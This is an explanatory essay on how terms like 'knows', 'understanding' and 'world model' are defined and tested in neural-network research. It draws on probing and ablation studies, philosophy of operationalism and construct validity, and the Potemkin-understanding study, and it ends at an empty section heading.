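# Informal and operational definitions in experimental research on neural networks

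## What informal and operational definitions are, and what cumulative research requires

An operational definition states how to test whether a term applies. Many of the central terms in neural network research have no such definition. For example, researchers run experiments to test whether a network "knows" a fact, holds a "concept" or builds a "world model". Two experiments can use the same term but measure different things, so readers need to know what each one measured before deciding whether the results agree.

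Suppose three researchers, Ruth, Omar and Ines, ask whether the same language model "knows" the tense of a sentence, meaning whether the main verb is in the past or the present. Ruth trains a simple program to guess the tense from the numbers the model computes midway through its processing. The program is right 95% of the time, so she concludes that the model knows tense. Omar trains the same kind of program on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represent single words before the model processes them. His program is right 93% of the time, so he concludes that the knowledge was already in the words and the model added almost nothing. Ines finds the pattern that Ruth's program relied on, deletes it from the model's numbers, and lets the model finish processing. The output stays the same, so she concludes that the model does not know tense in any sense that matters.

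All three measurements can be correct, because they test different things. Ruth tested whether tense is readable from the network's internal numbers, Omar tested whether the network's own processing made it readable, and Ines tested whether the output depends on one particular copy of that information. The word vectors for "walked" and "walks" differ, so most of the information about tense is there from the start. The network passes it along, and its later steps don't use the copy that Ines deleted. Their answers conflict only when they shorten them to "it knows" and "it doesn't".

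### Informal, operational and formal definitions

An informal definition conveys what a word means but does not specify which observations would show that the word applies. An example is "To know the tense of a sentence is to grasp when the event happened", which Ruth, Omar and Ines could all accept without changing their minds. Such definitions are a reasonable starting point. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) encourage researchers to start from intuition and turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They argue that much work stopped at the intuition, and that this has in some cases led to illusory progress. Their examples are the study of single neurons and the use of saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive.

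Operational definitions have a long history outside computing. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming described one as an agreed procedure for turning a concept into a measurement (*The New Economics for Industry, Government, Education*, 3rd ed., 2018). *Operational Definitions*, a US Navy training module based on his work, uses the example of a blanket labelled "50 percent wool". The label could mean that half the blanket's area is wool, that wool runs evenly through the whole, or that the blanket has two layers with wool on one side only. The module's definition requires the wool to be evenly spread and to make up half the total weight. To test a blanket, someone cuts ten two-inch squares from specified places, and a technician measures the proportion of wool in them by weight to decide whether the blanket passes.

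An exercise in *Operational Definitions* gives two definitions of "satisfactory" lubrication for a machine's bearings: an observer can see oil in the flow indicator, or the gauge at the most remote bearing reads at least 15 pounds per square inch. A machine that meets one definition may not meet the other. Two engineers who disagree about whether the lubrication is satisfactory can quickly find out that they were looking at different instruments, but they can't tell from the definitions which one to trust.

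The Navy module divides an operational definition into a criterion, a test and a decision. For experiments on networks a division into four parts is more useful. The object is the thing measured: which network, which stage of its processing, which sentences. The procedure is what the experimenter does to the object and the quantity that comes out. The comparison is a second measurement that gives the first its meaning, such as the score from guessing or from the raw input. The pass rule is the result that counts as a "yes", and it carries more weight if the experimenter sets it in advance. For the invented example, with thresholds as invented as the rest, the parts look like this:

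| | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Numbers from the middle of the network | The same numbers, and the word vectors | The pattern on which Ruth's program relies |
| Procedure | Train a program to guess the tense | Train one program on each | Delete the pattern and record the output |
| Comparison | Guessing, 50% | Accuracy from the word vectors | Deletion of a random pattern |
| Pass rule | At least 90% correct | At least 5 points above the word vectors | Output changes more than after the random deletion |
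| Result | 95%, pass | 2 points above, fail | No change, fail |

A formal definition is stated in mathematical terms, but it can be precise without being testable. Let h(x) be the numbers inside the network when it reads sentence x, and let t(x) be the tense of x. One could define "the network knows tense" to mean that some function g exists with g(h(x)) = t(x) for every English sentence x. This definition is exact, but it allows g to be any function, including a lookup table that lists the right tense for each set of numbers. Such a table exists whenever no two sentences of different tense produce exactly the same numbers, which can be true of a network that has learned nothing. Experiments can't settle whether g exists either, because after a thousand functions fail another might still work, and a function that succeeds on ten thousand sentences remains unchecked on all the others. To make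 the definition testable, one can restrict g to simple functions and specify a sample of sentences, a comparison and a required accuracy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) restricts the permitted functions for the same reason in its proposed definition of "world model".

### Networks and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a chain of functions. Each function turns one list of numbers into another, and its output is the input to the next. The functions contain adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the final output is useful. The network is a chain, so a researcher can cut it anywhere and write it as f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ is everything before the cut and f₂ is everything after.

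A layer is one step in a network's computation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. Information from an early layer can therefore remain in the total until the end, even if no later layer uses it.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a word vector before the first layer, and its usual task is to predict the next token.

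Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, so researchers speak of "directions". Moving along a direction for grammatical tense means changing all the numbers together in fixed proportions.

A probe is a simple function that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on examples with known answers and counts the errors on new ones. A good score shows that the property can be read from the activations, but a complicated probe may have computed the answer itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal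 workings of networks, describes a safeguard called a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs, made to see whether the output changes. Researchers use three kinds.

In an ablation, the researcher deletes part of what a network computes, such as a direction w in its activations h. Deleting w means subtracting the component of h along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the output gets worse and the deletion removed nothing else, the network was probably using what was deleted. An unchanged output is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path. This is why Ines's conclusion in the invented example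 went too far.

Patching replaces a network's activations in one run with activations from another. A researcher might record the activations for "She walked home", run the network on "She walks home", and insert the recorded activations at one layer. If the continuation shifts to the past tense, the inserted activations carried information that the rest of the network uses.

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, so that the network runs with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The researcher chooses v, often as the average difference between activations for two kinds of text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports steering tense and aspect (the grammatical difference between "she walks" and "she is walking") while the model generates whole sentences, and also uses probes.

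A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. "Responsible" can mean that the behaviour degrades when they remove the circuit, or that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour when they disable everything else. These are separate tests, and Barez and colleagues note that a circuit rarely passes both while staying small.

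A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or "feature", will represent something a person can recognise. The builder must choose how many entries can be active at once and what form the auxiliary network takes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainable AI, cites these choices as an example of missing definitions, because no formal account connects them to what the resulting dictionary explains.

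### What makes research cumulative

Research is cumulative when a later result can raise or lower confidence in an earlier claim, or narrow the claim. If someone repeats Ruth's measurement on new sentences, getting 95% again raises confidence in the claim, and getting 60% lowers it. A score of 95% in English and 60% in Finnish narrows the claim to English, or at least excludes Finnish. This requires the later study to test the same claim as the earlier one, or a claim whose relation to the earlier one is clear.

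Research on tense in real networks has followed the same pattern. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. For tense, they trained the probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000 others, with equal numbers of past and present and no main-verb form appearing in both sets. They interpreted a probe's success to mean that the encoder stores readable information about tense. Like Omar, they also tested a plain average of the word vectors, which scored 89.1%, while their 24 encoders ranged from 78.2% to 91.5%. Only 11 encoders beat the word-vector average, including one that beat it narrowly with random weights and no training.

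This is because most sentences keep to one tense throughout. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so averaging the word vectors usually reveals it. Someone who saw only the encoders' scores could easily have credited the encoders with results that come mostly from the word vectors and from the consistent use of tense in English prose.

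Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, then reused the earlier study's set-up but changed the training data. They trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with that task, since it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from the encoders with 78% to 83% accuracy, almost the same as from encoders trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. In a further experiment, on the full training data, they started training with random word vectors instead of ready-made ones, and accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 63%. The 2018 finding that tense is readable from sentence encoders still holds, but the results undercut the common inference in work with probes that a readable property is used for the task. The later study could distinguish readability from use because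 it kept the probing task and varied one thing at a time.

Ablation can also test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical properties from a language model's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. For comparison, they deleted an equal number of random directions. Deleting grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, while deleting the markers for the start of a phrase raised it by 0.21 points. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much deleting it lowered accuracy. These results weaken the general inference that a model uses a property because a probe can read it well. They don't settle anything about tense in particular, because none of the deletions that gave these figures was of tense.

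*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) keeps the original question but replaces the deletion method with two others, which are expected to remove the target property more precisely. It also spells out the test in four steps. The property must be present, deleting it must lower performance, deleting it must lower performance more than a random deletion of the same size does, and restoring it must bring performance close to its original level. Because the procedure is explicit, a reader can identify exactly where a new result departs from the old one.

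Much research lacks this continuity. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering by how far behaviour shifts, although all three can be used to steer a model. They also find that many studies lack simple comparisons, and they think the field needs shared evaluation protocols to become a cumulative science.

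When two studies seem to conflict, the dispute may be about facts or about words. Li and colleagues recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. One way to find out is to describe a set of experiments in full and ask each side to predict the results. Ruth and Omar would predict the same numbers for every experiment in the table, so they disagree about the word "knows", and more measurements wouldn't resolve their disagreement. If Ruth expected 95% from a new batch of sentences and Omar expected 60%, they would disagree about a fact, and could settle it in an afternoon by running the experiment.

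Agreement between studies needs the same check. Suppose one laboratory trains a probe, another steers a model towards the past tense, and both report that their networks "know" tense. The laboratories use the same word, but they ran different experiments, so neither has replicated the other's result.

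## Philosophical arguments for and against defining terms by their tests

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. He would have said that two laboratories that test "knowing tense" in different ways are studying different concepts. Philosophers call his view operationalism, and most of them now reject it as a theory of meaning. Their objections to Bridgman's definition of length also apply to an operational definition of "knows".

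### Bridgman's thesis and its origins in physics

Bridgman studied matter under extreme pressure. He reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down, according to Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Each time he broke his own record, he needed a new way to measure the pressure he had reached.

Einstein's special theory of relativity gave Bridgman a second reason to worry about measurement. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein recognised that judging this takes a different operation from judging whether two events in one place are simultaneous. He proposed sending a beam of light from each event to the midpoint between them and seeing whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought that if physicists had asked earlier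 how they would check whether distant events were simultaneous, they would not have needed a revolution to correct them.

Bridgman's main example was length. We can measure a table with a ruler, but astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light on its way there and back, and for a remote star they rely on long chains of inference. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly different concepts and that each set of operations should have its own name. He let scientists keep a single name if two procedures gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both would work. He thought this agreement justified the shared name on practical grounds, but doubted that it was safe to infer a single underlying quantity.

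In the invented example, the thesis replaces "knows tense" with three terms, one for each procedure, so Ruth, Omar and Ines no longer disagree.

### The objection that instruments could never disagree

Suppose a mercury thermometer and an air thermometer are in the same bath of hot oil, and one reads 203 degrees while the other reads 200. An engineer would say that at least one of them is wrong. But if each procedure defines its own concept, both readings are correct. The philosopher Donald Gillies concluded more generally that when a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, and it makes no sense to ask whether it measures what it should.

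If each test defined its own concept, results could not accumulate across methods. Readings from mercury thermometers would neither support nor undermine a claim based on air thermometers, because the two would be about different things. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in 1966 that concepts of length and temperature would multiply without end. He argued that science aims at a simple and unified account, and that scientists often have to change the operations that first defined a term as they discover more laws. If a concept is identical with its operations, any such change replaces it with a new concept.

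Taken strictly, the thesis is a problem even for repeated measurements. *Operationism again*, a reply to the psychologist Randolph Grace, points out that measuring with two rulers, or with one ruler on two occasions, involves more than one operation. To count the results as measurements of one length, we need a concept of length independent of them all. Bridgman came close to this problem when he discussed measuring a moving street car. He wondered whether it would matter if the experimenter jumped on from behind or let the car pick him up in front, and answered that experiments would have to decide. But an experimenter who compares the two ways of boarding is already treating them as ways of measuring the same thing.

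Bridgman's own view was less crude than the one his critics attacked. In 1938 he conceded that his statement identifying meanings with operations went too far when read out of context. He also accepted theoretical notions that connect with measurements only indirectly, and he thought stress inside a solid body was physically real because physicists could get at it through several distinct operations. The objection does not refute his view that somebody has to demonstrate that different methods measure one concept, which many critics took for granted.

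The objection refutes the claim that a test gives the whole meaning of a term, but it is compatible with the more modest requirement, illustrated by the Navy's wool blanket, that people who use a term should say how to test for it.

### Partial definitions

In the 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found a logical fault in simple operational definitions. "Soluble" seems to mean "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves". But in standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so a wooden match that burns up without ever touching water would count as soluble. Carnap instead defined the term only for objects that undergo the test: if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble exactly when it dissolves. This definition leaves open whether the match is soluble, and other tests can extend the term to further cases.

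Because such a definition is partial, a term can have several. Let C be the property, T₁ and T₂ the conditions of two tests, and R₁ and R₂ the results that count as a pass:

T₁ → (C ↔ R₁)

T₂ → (C ↔ R₂)

Together these imply T₁ ∧ T₂ → (R₁ ↔ R₂), which means that anything that undergoes both tests passes both or fails both. Experiments can refute that, so two instruments can give conflicting results about one thing. Ruth's test and Ines's test gave opposite results on the same model, so they can't both be partial definitions of "knows tense". Researchers have to give up one of the tests or split the term in two, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

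Hempel described a theory as a network in which concepts are the knots and laws are the threads between them. Only some of the threads need to reach observations, and a concept gets its meaning from its place in the whole network.

### Construct validity and the convergence of methods

Psychologists turned this view into a research procedure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for a quality, such as proneness to anxiety, for which no single measurement is an adequate standard. A construct's "nomological network" is the system of laws that connects it with other constructs and with observations. To validate a test, a psychologist derives predictions from the network and checks them.

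Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that has a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) If a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can answer that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore also imagine that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A measure of academic ambition should correlate with vocational aims, so the colleague's interpretation becomes implausible.

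When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory linking the construct to observations is wrong, or the experiment had a flaw. A researcher who responds by changing the theory must collect fresh data, since the revised theory may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample.

This procedure lets the results of different instruments conflict, but only for people who share a network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility. Cronbach and Meehl note that the same evidence may convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Ruth and Omar are in the same position. The remedy is to state the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. This was difficult in psychology, whose theories Cronbach and Meehl themselves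 described as crude and half-explicit.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that researchers can make before they have much theory. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods that differ as much as possible. Convergent validation requires different methods of measuring the same trait to agree. Discriminant validation requires measures of the same trait to agree more closely than measures of different traits. Campbell and Fiske openly departed from Bridgman's rule of one concept for each set of operations, because a researcher with a single method can't separate the trait from the peculiarities of the method.

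Measurements of a trait can depend heavily on the test used. In 1934 Kelley and Krey measured courtesy, honesty and other traits in schoolchildren, using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with the word test for courtesy. That word test correlated slightly more, at .14, with classmates' ratings of honesty. Someone who saw only the .74 might have concluded that courteous children are honest, but the correlation was probably due more to how classmates rate one another.

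Studies of neural networks run the same risk. Ten studies that all train linear probes share whatever faults linear probes have. Campbell and Fiske called agreement between very similar methods "reliability" and agreement between very different methods "validity", so agreement among these ten studies is close to reliability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their two checks for validity to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how models rank on tests of the same concept and on tests of different concepts.

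If two methods fail to converge, both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or, as Campbell and Fiske add, the trait may not be a single thing. Researchers who reach that last conclusion use separate names, as Bridgman wanted, but they have evidence for the split. *Operationism again* objects that convergence can't save operationalism, since convergence makes sense only if the concept is distinct from the operations. That is correct, and Campbell and Fiske can accept it, because they had already given up the idea that one test defines a concept and still required only that concepts have tests.

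### How thermometers improved without a true standard

When two methods differ, their agreement in other cases doesn't show which one to trust. Thermometer makers faced a severe form of this problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperatures, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

*Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided the difficulty in the 1840s. He tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details that ought not to matter, without trying to decide which thermometer was true. A body has only one temperature at a time, so a type of thermometer that gives several readings for it can't be right. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, because the glass also expands and each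 kind expands differently. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

In this way he could reject an instrument without having a better one to compare it with. Thermometers that disagree among themselves can't all be right, but agreement doesn't prove them accurate, because they may share an error.

Cronbach and Meehl used an earlier part of the same history. People first judged heat by touch, and they took an interest in mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. They then found that observers agreed well on the readings, and that thermometers showed natural regularities more sharply, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then people no longer treated touch as the standard for judging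 heat, although it had been their original reason for taking thermometers seriously.

An exact procedure can also give badly wrong results. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, so he built a scale based on the amount of shrinkage, with zero at red heat. This operation was about as clear as Bridgman could have wanted. Wedgwood then used the expansion of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, and arrived at 21,877 degrees for his air furnace. His figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, as chemists had learned from bad experiences with silver crucibles.

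Daniell based his objection on rough knowledge of fires, fuel and crucibles. Some of Bridgman's critics held that only a theory can show whether two procedures measure the same quantity. Chang answers that practical operations can also link the two procedures, even operations that measure nothing, such as melting iron without knowing precisely how hot it is.

Regnault's check also applies to neural networks. A researcher can retrain a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary and see whether the same entries reappear. Sometimes one entry splits into several finer ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the number of entries depends on the experimenter's choices and that researchers lack a principled basis for choosing. They question whether this is a failure. A network may have no single correct division into parts,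 just as a biologist can study an animal's organs or its cells and neither level is wrong.

Regnault could assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, so disagreement between his instruments counted against them. Unless we similarly assume that a network has one correct set of features, two different dictionaries don't show that either is wrong. Someone who claims to have found "the" features of a network makes that assumption, so splitting is evidence against their claim. Claiming only to have found a useful description doesn't require the assumption.

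### Explication and the case for vague concepts

Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. In 1950 he proposed judging a replacement on four criteria rather than as simply true or false, because the old concept has no exact boundary to match. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use, and fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it. It should also be as simple as the other criteria allow.

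One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which in older everyday usage covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. They gave up some similarity to the everyday concept for greater fruitfulness, since more general statements hold for cold-blooded animals with gills than for everything that swims.

Ruth's definition of "knows tense" is exact and simple. Whether it is fruitful depends on what else is true of the networks that pass the test. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes recover tense even from encoders trained on tasks for which tense was not useful, which suggests that passing the test may predict little else about a network.

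The philosopher Uljana Feest defends imprecise concepts, starting from the observation that researchers usually learn whether a concept is fruitful only after working with it for some time. In *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Feest (2010) treats concepts as tools for investigating things scientists still know little about. Her example is implicit memory. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she explained that psychologists found people could do badly on ordinary memory tests and well on priming tests, which detect the effect of earlier exposure without asking anyone to recall it. The psychologists posited a distinct kind of memory and used priming tests as a preliminary definition. On her reading, most of them never believed that implicit memory was just a score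 on those tests, and they expected to find out more and develop other measures.

On this account, an operational definition is a working assumption that a later test can correct, so the objection about instruments that never disagree no longer applies. Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, adds that validity comes in degrees. A test may be valid for a "lumpy" construct, which covers two or more distinct phenomena, but not for a finer one.

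The scholars of biology Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Evelyn Fox Keller have argued that the word "gene" was productive partly because nobody fixed its meaning. Geneticists who crossed fruit flies used it for whatever explained the patterns of inheritance they saw, while molecular biologists came to use it for a stretch of DNA. Sharing the word helped these groups use each other's results. If geneticists in 1910 had insisted that a gene was only a pattern in the offspring of crosses, later work on DNA might have seemed to be about something else.

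Defining a term precisely too early can also lead researchers to study the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl describe a series of studies that defined "empathy" as a judge's skill in predicting how a person would answer a questionnaire, after observing that person briefly. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so a high score was not evidence that the judge could understand a particular person.

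But the empathy case supports both sides. The definition misled several research groups, and its exactness also allowed a mathematical analysis that nobody could have carried out on "empathy is feeling what others feel".

The history of the gene is also mixed, because geneticists shared a loosely defined word but used strict tests. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer applied such tests to a virus that infects bacteria and found that the units of function, mutation and recombination differed in size. He named them the cistron, the muton and the recon. Without the tests, he could not have discovered that "gene" covered several things.

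The historical evidence also has a selection problem, because historians study "gene" for its success, and a fair test would have to include loose concepts that led nowhere. Feest herself acknowledges that a concept with strong intuitive appeal may not survive as a scientific construct. The biological cases support keeping the general term open while each group states its own tests exactly. They do not support claiming that a network "has a concept" without saying what was measured, since other groups would have nothing to correct or build on.

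### Three accounts of validity for claims about language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three theories of validity and asks which suits the claim that a language model can "reason" when the evidence is a benchmark score.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity is the most demanding. Under this account, a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Defenders could appeal to research on networks' internal workings, but he replies that this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours,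 such as addition.

In their inferential account, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it, and they set aside the question of what exists. Freiesleben objects that this account gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" is.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to test results. Borsboom objected that few, if any, psychological terms can get a clear meaning this way. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy.

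He would have researchers proceed in four steps:

1. Specify the network before writing any test, including the tasks that make up reasoning and its expected relations to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with independent benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for each ability, and see whether the correlations across models match the network. Reasoning should go together with working memory, for instance, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
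4. Where they don't match, revise the benchmarks or the network.

For the network itself, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported hierarchy of human mental abilities. This keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, but he admits that abilities in language models may be organised differently. He also thinks that when theory and scores conflict, researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. But if a human theory doesn't fit language models, the mismatch will show up as unexpected correlations, and researchers who blame the benchmarks may explain away this evidence against the theory.

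The case against the causal account is weaker for narrow claims. When Ines deletes a pattern from a model's activations and observes the output, she tests a causal claim directly, without needing a theory of human abilities. Freiesleben accepts that findings about internal mechanisms can partially support the causal account, but for complex abilities he wants robust links between internal structures and the broad patterns of behaviour that people call reasoning. Even with those links, researchers would still have to decide which behaviours count as reasoning, and they could not settle that by intervening on the network.

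## Surveys and audits of how researchers use the terms

Several groups have polled researchers about words such as "understanding", or counted how many published papers define what they measure. They found that definitions are often missing or disputed. Counting alone can't show whether this leads to wrong conclusions.

### A survey on whether language models could understand

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents also guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, and their guesses averaged 49%.

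The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, so a more representative sample might have given a lower overall figure.

Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined in their survey because they thought any definition would risk prejudging the answer and that some respondents would reject it. They told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it.

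Whether someone agrees that a model trained on text could understand language depends on what they think "understand" should mean and on what they think a model could do. Suppose Ruth and Omar both expect that such a model will one day answer questions about any novel as well as a good reader. Ruth calls that understanding, so she agrees with the statement. Omar thinks nobody can understand the word "apple" without experience of actual apples, so he disagrees. Ines uses "understand" as Ruth does but expects that these models will always lose track of what happens in long novels, so she also disagrees. Omar and Ines give the same answer, but only Ines disagrees with Ruth about what models will be able to do, which an experiment could settle.

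The related questions had the same problem. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other kinds of data. Some respondents may have thought that images contain information that text lacks, which is a factual matter. Others may have thought that words have meaning only through their connection to things, which is largely a matter of definition. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure understanding.

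Many respondents commented that they would have preferred a fixed definition, but only 3–5% marked a question as ill-posed. A survey could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking people to predict the results of specific tests. The 2022 poll achieved a different purpose, which was to show that about half the audience will disagree with a writer who takes either answer for granted.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers from several fields what "intelligence" means in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Respondents agreed most on three criteria: generalization, adaptability and reasoning. These answers suggest what researchers have in mind, but experimenters still need a test for each criterion.

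### Potemkin understanding, an attempt at a test

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried to make "understanding" testable by asking why exams work for people. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a short test can expose a misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

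They express this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each piece 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having the whole concept right:

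if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers every question in the test set S but its interpretation differs elsewhere from the correct one, f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. The definition implies that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

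Nobody can list everything in F, so Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition of the concept as a practical substitute for a keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept by asking it to judge whether examples were genuine, produce an example that met given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

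The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate, which is the failure rate after a correct definition, was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

The 0.55 is double the models' actual error rate, about 27.5%, on questions about whether an example is genuine. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. This is an ordinary correction for guessing. If a is the share of correct answers, the score above chance is (a − ½)/(1 − ½) = 2a − 1, which falls short of a perfect score of 1 by 2(1 − a). *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers.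 The post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, although the caption to the original table says that only the classification figures were scaled.

One of its more serious objections is that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they have learned, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this with a simulation that required several correct judgements of examples in addition to the definition. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly.

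The study also lacks human scores for comparison. Its main text argues from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. But if economics students who can define Pareto optimality also misjudge a quarter of the examples, an error rate of 27.5% doesn't show anything peculiar to models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a reason to collect human scores. It changed a single word in problems about everyday cause and effect and found that people and 46 language models often failed in similar ways. Those problems didn't test whether anyone could apply a definition, so the result is only indirect evidence about keystones.

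The 2025 study also tested whether models were consistent with themselves, which required no outside grader. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example of the concept. The average rate of inconsistency was 0.22, doubled so that 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing. Models also wrote new questions based on a standard benchmark, answered them and graded their own answers. The average failure rate there was 0.62, doubled in the same way.

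The models ranked very differently on these two measures, so which model "understands" best depends on the measure used. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were the least consistent about their own examples, at 0.64 and 0.61, but they had two of the three lowest failure rates among the nine models that graded their own answers.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured the self-consistency of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. They compared it with how often the models repeated physician-confirmed errors in clinical cases. The more consistent models made more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. A model can apply a wrong idea consistently, so consistency and freedom from error need separate names and separate tests.

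Although its main assumption is doubtful, the keystone definition has been useful because critics can point to the exact step they reject, and anyone can test that step by giving the same questions to people.

### What researchers mean by "world model"

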